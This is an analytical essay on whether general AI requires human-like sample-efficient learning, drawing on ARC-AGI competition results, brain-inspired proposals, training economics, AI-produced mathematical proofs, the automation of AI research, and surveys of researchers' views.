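ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* set entrants a target of 85% on private puzzles, within fixed limits on computing. In 2025 the winning team, NVARC, scored 24% at about $0.20 a puzzle. According to Faisal, four teams passed 85% in 2026 and Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, a score also reported in EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026). The systems ran offline, so they couldn't query a large commercial model.

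According to Frieder, one of the leading entries used several copies of an open language model, each of which wrote and tested programs for a puzzle in a separate workspace. Another agent then inspected their solutions and revised the answers. The model has 176 billion parameters, so it had to be heavily compressed to fit on four modest graphics processors. The entry could run for 12 hours, which allowed an average of up to about 12 minutes of processor time for each of the competition's 240 hidden puzzles. Frieder credits many complementary choices, including reinforcement learning in one of the submissions, rather than any single component.

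Case and Danger took the opposite approach with AlexNot, which contains no neural network. It searches for programs that compress the examples, meaning that the program plus a list of its errors is as short as possible. It changes promising programs a little at a time, imitating evolution, and uses hand-written pattern detectors to guide the search. Because it keeps many candidate programs, it can also estimate how confident to be in an answer. AlexNot scored 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles at $0.000035 per puzzle. The 2025 competition systems cost more than 5,000 times as much. A combination of AlexNot and NVARC's network scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard, so the two probably solve partly different puzzles.

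Some small networks also do well with no pre-training on text. Vakde's network trains on both the training puzzles and the example pairs of the test puzzles. It learns a separate code for each puzzle, which lets it reuse what the puzzles have in common. The Tiny Recursive Model, which won the top paper award in ARC Prize's 2025 competition, has only 7 million parameters and repeatedly revises its draft answer.

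| System | Score | Puzzles | Cost or size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-Chia Chen's winning entry | 91.25% | ARC-AGI-2, private | Competition limits |
| Frieder's agents | 87.22% | ARC-AGI-2, leaderboard | Four processors, 12 hours |
| Network trained from scratch | 35.69% | ARC-AGI-2, leaderboard | 76 million parameters |
| AlexNot with NVARC | 31.53% | ARC-AGI-2, leaderboard | Competition limits |
| AlexNot | 13.33% | ARC-AGI-2, public | $0.000035 a puzzle |
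| Vakde's network | 7% | ARC-AGI-2 | – |
| Vakde's network | 44% | ARC-AGI-1, public | $0.67 in total |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 45% | ARC-AGI-1 | 7 million parameters |

The scores come from different sets of puzzles, so small differences mean little. The large differences suggest that pre-training on text and code still helps a great deal, even with abstract puzzles that contain no words. But the 76-million-parameter network, trained only on grids, beat everything in the 2025 competition. That may be the more interesting result for sample efficiency.

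### Chollet's programme

Chollet left Google in late 2024 and founded a research company, Ndea, with Mike Knoop, his co-founder at ARC Prize. They plan to guide program search with deep learning. Chollet distinguishes abstraction by similarity, as when somebody recognises a face, from abstraction by exact structure, as when a programmer notices that two procedures are the same apart from one detail. Neural networks are good at the first kind, and he wants to use it to narrow the search for the second, much as a chess player uses intuition to pick a few moves to calculate. The system would write a new program for each task and save the useful parts in a growing library.

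A system would be strong evidence for this plan if its library helped it learn faster in domains its developers hadn't prepared it for. After learning to manage a warehouse, for instance, it should need fewer examples to learn hospital scheduling. The ARC-AGI-2 winners don't show this, since all the puzzles are of one kind.

The ARC-AGI-3 results are awkward for the plan. The symbolic rules that ARC Prize found in GPT-6 Astra's play are close to what Chollet thinks an intelligent system should produce, but Astra wrote them inside a language model, without a separate search engine or library. According to Faisal, ARC Prize thinks frontier AI can now work exhaustively through open problems once someone has formalised them, using the same planning, memory and exploration that the games require. Chollet doesn't necessarily share that view. If it is right, the harder part is deciding what the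 problem is, which has to happen before a search for short programs can begin.

### Proposals drawn from the brain

Three other proposals start from the brain's learning machinery. Steven Byrnes thinks that most of the brain, including the cortex, begins life knowing very little and learns with a powerful general algorithm that nobody has discovered yet. Older structures such as the hypothalamus and brainstem supply inborn drives. He expects the algorithm to be fairly simple, so once somebody finds it, a machine using it might improve very suddenly. The flexibility of the cortex is some evidence for his view. In people born blind, areas that normally handle vision take part in reading Braille.

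Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, is sceptical in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*. He notes that researchers have proposed learning rules based on biology since 1949, and that all of them do worse than the standard training method or at best about as well. This is evidence against the rules tried so far, but only weak evidence against one that neuroscientists have yet to observe. A program would confirm Byrnes's view if it started from random weights, got roughly a childhood's worth of experience without a huge library of human text, and then picked up unfamiliar skills about as fast as a teenager. If language models first learned trades that take months to learn, and did so at human speed, the undiscovered algorithm might still exist, but general AI wouldn't need it.

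Adam Marblestone, who runs the non-profit Convergent Research, puts more weight on what the brain learns to predict or pursue. A language model's pre-training has one simple loss function, but Marblestone suspects that the brain evolved many specialised ones, which train different parts of it at different ages. Newborns, for example, tend to look at face-like patterns, which gives the rest of the brain plenty of practice with faces.

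Detailed maps of the brain's wiring could show whether such training signals exist and where they go. It would be more important to test whether an artificial network with these signals learns more from the same small amount of data than an otherwise identical network without them. A gain in learning accounting software would be much better evidence than a gain in recognising faces, because evolution can't have prepared anyone for accounting software.

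Gwern's own proposal is to train extremely large networks on small, varied and carefully filtered collections of data, with a very high learning rate, which is the size of each training step. Imagine a single weight rolling towards the bottom of a valley. Each step multiplies its distance from the bottom by

1 − learning rate × steepness

where steepness measures how sharply the valley curves. With a learning rate of 0.5 and a steepness of 1, the distance halves at every step. With a steepness of 10, the factor is −4, so the weight overshoots and lands four times further away on the other side. A high learning rate therefore throws the network out of steep valleys, and it can settle only in wide ones. Many researchers think solutions in wide valleys generalise better, because small changes don't ruin them.

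Gwern thinks brains may learn in roughly this way. That would explain why people are bad at remembering text word for word, while GPT-3 could often memorise pages after one reading. It would also explain why people seem far harder to fool with the tiny image changes that mislead neural networks. The proposed network would perform poorly until near the end of training, so developers who judged it early would give up on it.

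Gwern suggests testing this by training models with several trillion parameters for relatively few steps, then trying them on arithmetic, small images and examples designed to mislead. Success would support the claim about generalisation, but it would matter for this dispute only if the model also learned new skills from less data. There are reasons to doubt the proposal. Well-chosen weight decay can lead to solutions that generalise without a dramatic jump, and Kim and colleagues got only about fivefold savings from larger models and much stronger weight decay. Gwern also grants that networks learn about as well as people from small amounts of data in several like-for-like comparisons, which leaves less for the proposal to explain.

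### Whether built-in knowledge loses to computation

Richard Sutton made the standard objection to hand-built priors in a 2019 essay, The Bitter Lesson. Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision repeatedly built their own understanding into their programs. This helped for a while, but general methods overtook these programs as computers became cheaper. Sutton named two such methods, learning and search, so his objection applies to AlexNot's hand-written detectors and EMPA's ready-made game language, but not to program search itself.

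The results of 2026 mostly fit this pattern. EMPA needed a list of objects and a language that suited its games. Five years later, frontier models worked out unfamiliar games from a grid of colours, and Rodionov's carefully designed procedure helped the better model less, at least when both reasoned at length. Yet the models did it largely by writing programs and rules, so supporters of program search seem to have been right about the form a fast learner's knowledge would take, but wrong that people would have to build the system that writes the programs by hand.

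They can still point out that the language model's skill at programming comes from pre-training on an enormous amount of human code, while AlexNot needs only a few built-in assumptions and 30 seconds of an ordinary processor's time for each puzzle. AlexNot's approach would have the advantage in a domain with little written material, provided that somebody knows which assumptions to build in.

Both approaches also depend on checking a program against examples. This works well for a grid or a game, where a single wrong cell shows that a rule is wrong. It can also work with noisy measurements. Case and Danger used a version of AlexNot to rediscover real scientific equations from sparse data. In office work, where preferences are vague and feedback comes late, a better search or a better programmer won't help much until the system can tell which of its programs is failing.

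## Whether general AI needs human-like learning

The pessimists' first premise is that general AI must learn new domains about as fast as people do. This could be wrong in two ways. A system that learns slowly might still do most work, because developers can spread the cost of its training over a huge number of users. Or it might do AI research well enough to discover a faster way of learning, so people would not have to.

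### Paying for a skill once

Dwarkesh Patel argues in his June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast that developers can be "ludicrously inefficient" in training a model and still make money. A model can read every public repository on GitHub, the code-sharing site, and then any number of copies can work at once. Nobody would train a person who needed to read that much to become a competent programmer, because that person could still work on only one project at a time.

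As an example with invented numbers, suppose it costs $100 million to teach a model to prepare a common kind of tax return, including expert examples and computing power. Teaching a person costs $10,000, and each person prepares 5,000 returns in a career.

| Returns prepared | People needed | Cost of training the people, per return | Cost of training the model, per return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 | $2 | $20,000 |
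| 500,000 | 100 | $2 | $200 |
| 50 million | 10,000 | $2 | $2 |
| 1 billion | 200,000 | $2 | $0.10 |

If we count only training, the model breaks even when it does the work of 10,000 people, because it costs 10,000 times as much to train as one person. The same rule holds for any ratio. Counting wages as well usually lowers the break-even point. If each return costs $100 in wages but only $5 in computing, the model pays for itself after about a million returns, or the work of about 200 people.

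But this argument holds only if the skill stays useful. If the tax rules change every year and the model needs just as much training to learn them each time, each round of training covers only one year's tax returns.

Developers could also share what models learn after release. In his December 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel describes a suggestion by the AI researcher Beren Millidge that agents could do jobs and bring their lessons back to a central model. Patel expects diminishing returns, because the millionth AI consultant is unlikely to learn much that the others missed. But sharing lessons would spread the effort of learning a common job even further.

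### Work that nobody can prepare for

For rare skills, however, Patel thinks people are valuable because nobody has to build a training loop for each task they learn. He describes a dinner where a biologist said that AI would struggle with part of her work, which was looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel thinks the researcher missed the point. Each laboratory prepares its slides differently, so developers would need one training loop for this laboratory's macrophages and another for each of its other small tasks.

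The rule from the tax example explains why efficient learning matters for rare skills. If only three people in the world need a skill, training a model in it is worth paying for only if it costs little more than training three people, or if the model saves a lot in wages. Even if a slow learner could master the skill in principle, nobody would pay to train it.

The share of work that developers can't prepare a model for varies by job. Patel notes that bank tellers and travel agents did work predictable enough for companies to automate much of it before modern AI, while software engineers often face problems very different from anything in the training data. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in mid-2026. But he gives no figure for the overall share, and the economic argument depends on it.

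In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) goes further and argues that nobody can get good at most things without practising them in the real world. For most kinds of work, the internet contains descriptions and advice, but no record of anyone doing the work step by step. Training a model on this is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Programming is an exception because the code is the work. There is no equivalent of GitHub for negotiating a deal or raising money from investors, and learning more efficiently from data doesn't help if the data doesn't exist.

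Reed also doubts that simulations can fill the gap. A simulated restaurant can't show whether customers will like the menu, because customers themselves don't know until they try the food.

This is a good argument that AI has to do most jobs before it can master them. It also makes fast learning more valuable, though it doesn't show that fast learning is necessary. A new employee also starts without a record of how the job is done, and manages after a few months. A system that needed a thousand times as much practice would have to collect it from many workplaces, and some jobs exist at only one workplace.

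Ryan Greenblatt suggests a way around this to Patel in the August 2026 podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt*. Developers could train a model in a huge variety of environments where it has to work out what is going on, learn from feedback and deal with the consequences of its mistakes. The model could then start work at the chipmaker TSMC without any training on TSMC's work, and learn the job through something like in-context learning. Developers would need to train the general ability to learn only once, rather than train the model separately for each skill.

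He thinks this has already begun. By his estimate, a 2026 model can understand a large, unfamiliar code base in an hour about as well as a person after a few weeks. Its understanding then levels off, so it can't match someone who has worked on the code for two years. Models from early 2025 might have matched a person's first day. These are one researcher's impressions, but they fit test results. Models learned ARC-AGI-3's short games very efficiently, while earlier 2026 models barely improved with practice at the much longer Earthborne Rangers.

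Patel doubted that this would carry over to running Google or persuading a president, for example. He said a brilliant graduate put in charge of negotiations with Iran wouldn't know what to do. Greenblatt replied that a good generalist with some time to prepare and talk to people would do a pretty good job. If Greenblatt is right, a model would need to learn roughly as fast as the generalist, so his proposal is a way to meet the first premise rather than a reason to reject it.

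### What the proofs of 2026 show

Mathematics provides the clearest case of an AI system achieving something important without learning as efficiently as people do. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximations is NP-hard, meaning roughly that no efficient method is likely to exist. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction.

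A month later, OpenAI released a proof that the fastest possible method for multiplying two large n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^2.25 operations. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, so the system wasn't just repeating the field's opinion.

A proof that needs a new construction probably doesn't count as competence in a new domain. The construction was new, but the concepts it built on, the earlier results and the standard for a correct proof were all familiar. Similarly, a chemist who makes a major discovery after 30 years in chemistry hasn't shown that they could learn law quickly. The proof is better evidence of out-of-distribution generalisation, since nobody had solved the problem before. To test fast learning, researchers could give a model a short introduction to a branch of mathematics invented after its training, then compare how many worked examples the model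 and a graduate student each need before they can prove theorems in it.

In August, Patel raised the related objection that AI had produced impressive specific results, such as counterexamples to conjectures, but nothing like the invention of topology or group theory. Greenblatt answered that AI was already producing small new theories, and that founding group theory is among the greatest achievements in mathematics. The Unique Games proof, two months later, supports Greenblatt's view that such achievements lie on a continuum, although a construction that settles one conjecture is still far from a new field.

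The proofs refute the claim that a system must learn like a person to have important new ideas. They are much weaker evidence about office work such as negotiation, where no software can check whether the result was as good as it could have been.

### Letting AI find the missing method

According to Patel, AI companies plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, expects the first part to happen. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in May that he now believed AI would automate AI research from end to end. For the plan to lead to general AI, three things have to be true:

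- Systems that learn slowly can do the research.
- They can check quickly whether a new way of learning works.
- They don't have to wait too long for experiments.

### Whether slow learners can do the research

The writer on the Effective Altruism Forum who argues from data efficiency thinks the plan to automate the research is circular, because an AI that can't do research can't do the research needed to give it that ability. Patel made a similar objection in December 2025, calling it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's basic learning abilities would solve a problem that people had worked on for most of a century.

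The objection to using slow-learning AI to design a fast learner assumes that only a fast learner can do this. Evolution is a counterexample, since it produced the human brain by blind trial and error. That took hundreds of millions of years, so it doesn't show that a company could succeed in a practical amount of time, but it does show that the plan isn't circular. Whether the plan works depends on how good at research a slow learner can become.

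By late 2026, AI agents could do research quite well under supervision. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September that the company had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. But people still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue, and high-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

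OpenAI's November update showed similarly uneven results. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex programming tasks related to running models. The forum writer's claim in late 2025 that language models were useless for research, except as search engines, is out of date. Whether they can take over the parts of research that people still do is an open question.

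Patel also takes the companies' efforts to teach models consulting skills, such as making slides, as evidence that they don't believe in their own plan, since an automated researcher wouldn't need those skills. This is weak evidence, because a company that expects a breakthrough in three years still needs something to sell until then.

*Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, gives more weight to slow learning than most optimists do. It accepts that a lack of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research. Models have plenty of code to learn from, but much less material showing good judgement about what to investigate. If reinforcement learning keeps generalising poorly, developers may have to build training data for most parts of a researcher's job.

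It also describes a disadvantage called the paradigm tax. Models mastered the transformer by learning from millions of blog posts, tutorials and programs that use it, rather than by reading the paper that introduced it. When models doing AI research invent something equally important, there will be no such material, so they may understand their own invention less well than the methods they inherited from people. A few write-ups wouldn't be enough to teach it to their successors. The models could generate millions of examples instead, but this would take significant extra resources, and text written by models is often less useful for training than text written by people.

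Data quality is a further obstacle. Developers now improve their data largely by drawing on what human experts know. Once AI is better than the experts, it will have to produce better examples than any that exist. Forethought thinks this is possible, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it, but it expects progress to be slower.

Forethought concludes that this handicap would slow AI progress without preventing it from accelerating. Suppose three successive advances would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months. If the handicap makes each one take 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and each is still twice as fast as the one before. This result depends on the handicap lengthening each advance by a similar proportion. If it doubled the time for the second advance and quadrupled it for the third, all three would take 12 months and progress would not accelerate.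 Forethought argues that the handicap should be about the same each time because every new method arrives without a library of human explanations. That is plausible, but nobody has yet been through such a step.

### Whether they can check their ideas quickly

Greenblatt thinks AI research suits present training methods even better than mathematics does. A model can train a small network on eight processors, see how well it does and try again. A researcher trying to double training speed can see when they are halfway there, whereas it is often hard to tell whether a proof is nearly finished. Improvements also tend to add up without interfering with one another. Developers could train a model to find subtle mistakes by planting a bug in a training recipe and rewarding the model for finding it.

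He considers decisions about very large experiments the weakest point. A company gets only a few attempts at these, and some have gone badly. People at OpenAI reportedly thought GPT-4.5 was something of a failure. Patel is more worried about what the small experiments measure. An AI that designs its successor can test the successor's programming in a data centre, but it can't find out there whether the successor would run a business well.

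Checking a new way of learning is harder than checking a faster training recipe, because researchers need to know how well it works on tasks unlike the ones they used to develop it. Reed doubts that automated researchers could judge this without a varied set of real problems. He cites a finding that human maintainers would reject almost half of the repairs that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test in which models repair real software.

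Forethought replies that people confuse trained networks with learning methods. A network trained on chess is useless at Go, but DeepMind's AlphaZero program taught itself to master both games using the same learning method. Engineers designed the transformer for text, but it also works for images, sound and robots. Human learning, too, has spread far beyond the tasks it evolved for. Automated researchers could therefore develop a method on programming and mathematics, then test it on World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and confusing government IT systems. A method that worked on all of these would probably work in an office.

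These examples are a biased sample, because methods that worked in only one setting didn't become famous. EMPA, for instance, learned simple video games about as efficiently as people, but only with a built-in language that suited those games. Forethought's procedure would reveal a failure like this if the test tasks really differ from the ones used in development. ARC Prize's private games already serve this purpose on a small scale.

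However, no digital test can cover everything that makes a job hard to learn. A researcher can run a game a thousand times in an afternoon, but can't repeat a year with a difficult client. Automated researchers could therefore plausibly find a method that learns quickly from clear feedback, but they would still have to test it in real jobs to see whether it works when feedback is vague and late. That would make the last stage of the search slow, as Reed expects, without stopping the search.

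### Whether experiments would hold them up

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes interviews with five researchers at leading AI companies. They considered a scenario in which their company replaced every employee with 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times faster than a person, giving it 900 times as much thinking. The researchers expected computing power for experiments to be a bottleneck. If a team spends half its time waiting for results, even infinitely fast thinking can only double its speed, unless the team also chooses better experiments.

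METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measured something similar in July. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. METR estimated that a 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. It then let agents work on the problem. After spending more than $10,000, it estimated that people become better value than agents at a budget of between $0 and $3,000, depending on the model. With $3,000, people and the best agents would each achieve an improvement of about 1.2%, and with more money people would do better. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real improvement, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made significant improvements.

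Experiments accounted for 70–90% of the cost of most runs, but this is weaker evidence for the bottleneck than it seems, because METR had given the agents constant access to powerful machines, which they probably used wastefully. METR also found that cheaper experiments wouldn't have changed the result much. The agents seem to have run out of good ideas before money, which counts more against the first condition than the third. Stronger models have come out since.

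Computing power could still limit progress towards better agents. OpenAI calls it a gating factor that may become more important as other obstacles shrink. Forethought pointed out in 2026 that some improvements work better in larger training runs. It said that if progress would be half as fast without ever-larger runs, this "could very plausibly block" a self-accelerating cycle of software improvements. Greenblatt thinks more labour would still help, especially with good intuitions about which experiments to run, and that companies can always get more attempts by training smaller models.

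But the plan doesn't need an accelerating cycle. Forethought and Greenblatt are mainly asking whether AI could make several years of progress in a single year. To get around the first premise, automated researchers need to find only one good way of learning, even if it takes a decade. The experiments may also need less data than usual. A method meant to learn from 200 million words can be tested on that many, as Kim and colleagues did with theirs, though it might need a very large network.

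A fast learner would still need access to workplaces. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore cameras, AI would have 300 years of experience within four months. Companies may refuse because their private knowledge protects them from competitors. Forethought expects many to accept deals in which an AI trained on their data works only for them. Each company would then have to pay for everything its AI learns instead of sharing the cost, so such a deal would make sense only if the AI learned efficiently.

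### What the premise supports under each definition

ARC Prize's definition requires AGI to acquire skills as efficiently as people, which makes the first premise true by definition, so we can't infer from it how much a slow learner could do. Under the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, the premise is mostly false because their tests require only small amounts of learning.

The occupational definitions are harder to judge because they set different thresholds. OpenAI's charter refers to outperforming people at "most economically valuable work", and common skills might be enough for that. In December 2025, Patel suggested a stricter standard, the complete automation of 95% of knowledge-work jobs. Suppose that 90% of the tasks in every job are common and the other 10% depend on a particular company or client. A system that has mastered only the common tasks does 90% of the work but fully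 automates none of the jobs. It would meet or nearly meet OpenAI's definition but fail Patel's. So the premise is probably true in practice under the stricter standard, though no one has measured the real percentages.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" as an alternative to AGI. If automated researchers could build a new specialist AI within days, this kind of intelligence could adapt quickly to new domains even if each specialist learned inefficiently.

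A system could also transform the world without meeting any of these definitions. Greenblatt argues that AI that was extremely good at designing chips, factories and robots would do so even if it were bad at politics. Patel compared it to arriving in the 18th century with steamships and the telegraph, which would matter a great deal even if the visitors understood Parliament poorly. Even where the first premise holds, it applies only to the finished system. The systems that help build it can learn slowly if they are good enough at research, so the pessimists' conclusion depends heavily on how far AI research can be automated.

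## What researchers believe, and what their disagreement shows

The pessimists' third premise is that researchers do not agree on a method that would learn as fast as people do. Surveys broadly support this, although few ask about methods and the best-known one predates all the results of 2026. It is much less clear that disagreement means no credible path exists, because experts have often disagreed about how to do something until shortly before somebody did it.

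### The survey that pessimists cite

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed its community for a report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). Asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, 76% of those who answered chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

The survey had 475 participants. About two-thirds worked mainly in academia and a fifth in corporate research. Just over half were in North America. They were volunteers rather than a random sample, and they could choose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning, but only 31% chose embodied AI, which covers robots and other systems with bodies. News reports such as TechSpot's present the 76% as a share of all 475. If as few people answered the questions on AGI as those on embodied AI, the 76% would be about 112 people out of 147.

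Self-selection is a bigger problem for another result that pessimists like. Of the 260 or so respondents who chose the topic of reasoning, 61.8% said that human-level reasoning would require AI to be at least half symbolic, meaning that it works with explicit rules and logic. That is about 160 people, a third of the whole sample. Of the 260, 79% said that reasoning was relevant to their own research, so they may well know more about it than others do, but they are also likely to think it important. The meaning of "half symbolic" is unclear too. GPT-6 Astra wrote logical rules for the ARC-AGI-3 games inside a neural network, and one could call that approach entirely neural or mostly symbolic.

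The word "current" causes similar trouble. The research group AI Impacts published a list of existing arguments, *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence*, in 2019. It defined current methods as known techniques that involve no "qualitatively new ideas", and admitted that this was not precise. *AGI, ASI, A\*I*, a post on John D. Cook's blog, says that when GPT-4 came out, some people thought something more was needed, and that developers have since added reasoning and the use of tools. Someone who told AAAI that scaling wouldn't be enough could regard the reinforcement learning of 2026 either as more scaling, which would count against their answer, or as part of what had been missing.

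Some of the panel's reasons are now out of date. The 24 researchers who wrote the report finished it in spring 2025. According to The Decoder, they saw that models struggled with long-term planning, could not learn continuously and had no structured memory of past episodes. Planning has since improved a lot. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), METR found in May that Anthropic's Mythos could do software tasks that take a skilled person about three hours, with 80% reliability. The experts the institute surveyed had expected the best model to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The criticism about continuous learning has held up better, since the leading agents still have fixed weights and depend on notes.

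The panel also expressed some optimism. Its chapter on embodied AI suggests that researchers may already have "some (or most?) of the building blocks" for a human-level agent, and identifies no intrinsic obstacle to building one.

### Surveys since then

In 2026, a series of posts on continual learning surveyed AI safety researchers about the topic. Ten of the people selected for the survey replied, and one of the ten asked for the answers not to be published. The series describes the survey as fairly low-effort. The results don't establish what the field thinks, but they do show how much a small group of people with similar interests can disagree. On 15 of the 18 numerical questions, the answers fell on both sides of the midpoint. On each of the three forecasting questions, the highest and lowest answers were 70 percentage points apart.

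Five of the seven people who answered gave less than a 50% chance that agents capable of continual learning would be widespread within three years. But four of six thought it more likely than not that the first AI able to do most of the world's jobs would be an agent of this kind.

Some of the disagreement was about wording. The survey required a continual learner to make lasting updates to itself while in use, and two people thought this ruled out a model that writes instructions for itself. Another gave widespread agents a 40% chance but would have said 65% for working prototypes. One suggested that companies might be closer than the survey assumed, because the agents they use internally may already share a lot through code and files of saved skills.

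The Forecasting Research Institute runs a larger and more careful survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), but most of its questions are about dates and effects. *Introducing LEAP* includes experts' own descriptions of AI's cognitive limitations. The April and May 2026 survey also included a question about what would enable or block AGI by 2040, but the institute's summary leaves out the answers. Wording matters here too. The institute revised its first report after a critic pointed out that guessing what other panelists will say is different from guessing what will happen.

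*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) found that about half the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts. The experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Forecasters who gave low odds on this kind of mathematics often argued that language models fundamentally couldn't do it and that it would take entirely new architectures. The AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October 2026 counts against that argument, although the conjecture isn't one of the prize problems.

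The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, predicts that capabilities will keep improving through 2030 but says it is substantially uncertain whether developers will overcome current shortcomings, including difficulty with unfamiliar interfaces and unusual problems. By September, the best models no longer had this difficulty in ARC Prize's games, though they may still have it in messier settings.

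### Who thinks what

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted under human direction, calls the question of whether scaling is enough "arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting". It points out that people may disagree about whether models will keep improving as companies spend more, or about whether those improvements lead to general intelligence. LeCun's doubts are mainly about the second.

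These are some of the best-known statements. Fortune (2025) is the source for LeCun's.

| Position | Who and when | In their words | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present methods are enough | Dario Amodei, October 2024 | Powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" | *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* |
| Present methods are enough | Nathan Lambert, August 2025 | "all we need to do is keep scaling systems" | Transformer |
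| A few more ideas | Demis Hassabis, about December 2025 | "maybe there's one or two big innovations needed" | *AGI, ASI, A\*I* |
| A few more ideas | Andrej Karpathy, by January 2026 | "three or four or five" big papers | Transformer |
| More than scale, but undisclosed | Ilya Sutskever, November 2025 | Doubts that "if you just 100x the scale, everything would be transformed" | *AGI, ASI, A\*I* |
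| A different base | Yann LeCun, February 2025 | "not going to get to human-level AI by just scaling up LLMs" | Fortune |

The date for Hassabis is approximate, because it comes from an anonymous website, *Roadmap to AGI*, which reports a similar remark.

The table simplifies these positions. Lambert and Karpathy were talking only about continual learning, not everything AGI requires. Amodei expects AI systems that are good at coding and research to build the next generation of models. The RAND report describes an opposing view, that present systems can't invent the architectures they lack and people will have to invent them.

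Sutskever's position is the hardest to classify. He complains that models generalise dramatically worse than people, which sounds like a call for a different base, but he hasn't said publicly what he would change. He might add only a single idea to existing networks.

We also can't predict how long the missing ideas will take to find by counting them. Karpathy expected a major change to the algorithms behind language models and thought continual learning was only a few papers away. But in October 2025 he also said it would take about a decade to fix the weaknesses of AI agents, which included poor computer use as well as the inability to learn continually.

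Researchers agree more than the third premise suggests. RAND's sceptics of scaling mostly expect the path to AGI to involve deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Sutton's and LeCun's designs use such networks, and Chollet wants to use them to guide his program search. The main dispute is about what the networks should learn from, what they should predict and what to combine them with.

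### Who has changed their mind

Sutskever is the most prominent person to have moved away from scaling. He helped build OpenAI's early language models, which were evidence that scaling worked, but by late 2025 he was saying that the age of scaling was giving way to an age of research.

By contrast, Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, concluded in February 2026 that in-context learning could close more of the gap than he had realised. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had looked through his old projects, found a data problem he had run into two months earlier and allowed for it in a new plan, which is the sort of thing a programmer learns on the job. Zvi Mowshowitz predicted in the same month that skill files and context would solve continual learning well enough and that this would be clear within the year, but the benchmarks of late 2026 don't show that yet.

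Most people seem to change their views on AI only a little. In the LEAP survey, 264 experts and experienced forecasters estimated AI's effect on society by 2040, and again about nine months later. On a ten-level scale, 74% stayed within one level of their first estimate, 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one. The question was about impact rather than methods, but if opinions about methods are as stable, the disagreement will probably last for some time.

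### From disagreement to "no credible path"

Even if researchers disagree, more is needed to reach the pessimists' conclusion. The full argument would be something like this:

1. Researchers disagree about which method would lead to general AI.
2. If there were a credible path, leading researchers would know about it.
3. If they knew about it, they would agree on it.
4. So there is no credible path.

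Leading researchers might not know about a credible path, because companies keep their methods secret. Those who did know about one would be even less likely to all agree on it. A path can be credible without being certain or the best available. NASA's engineers argued until 1962 about how to get to the Moon, although the 1961 plan already contained two workable ways.

Researchers may also disagree about methods because they have different goals. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe an "illusion of consensus" in which people use the term AGI as though they shared a goal, but differ over what it means and what a research agenda for it would include. Someone who wants a system that does most office work could reasonably accept a method that someone who wants human-like learning rejects.

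Disagreement can even be compatible with good odds. Suppose five teams are trying five methods, each with a 20% chance of success. An expert should bet against every one of them. But if the chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.8^5 = 67%

In practice the five approaches aren't independent. They might all fail for the same reason, such as having no good way to learn from vague feedback that arrives months late. If they always succeeded or failed together, the probability that at least one succeeds would still be only 20%. So the number of approaches matters less than whether they share a weakness.

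The pessimists have a better argument, which doesn't depend on disagreement among experts. *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* lists unsolved problems, such as learning from video. The writer accepts that somebody will solve them eventually, but says that anyone willing to "hand-wave away sub-problems" might as well do the same with AGI as a whole. This directly challenges the requirement that a credible path have a describable solution for every missing step. If the writer is right about the problems, it makes no difference whether experts agree, but if somebody can describe a solution and a way to test it, the path may be credible even though most experts prefer another one.

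### What history can and can't show

Experts disagreed about powered flight, for example, just before it succeeded. In 1901, the astronomer Simon Newcomb argued that a machine able to carry one person wherever they liked would require a new metal or a new force. Samuel Langley, who ran the Smithsonian Institution, was enlarging a small unmanned aircraft that had already flown. The Wright brothers thought the main problem was control and worked on it with gliders, though Wilbur told Orville that year that people wouldn't fly for fifty years. In December 1903, Langley's full-size machine crashed into the Potomac for the second time, nine days before the Wrights flew.

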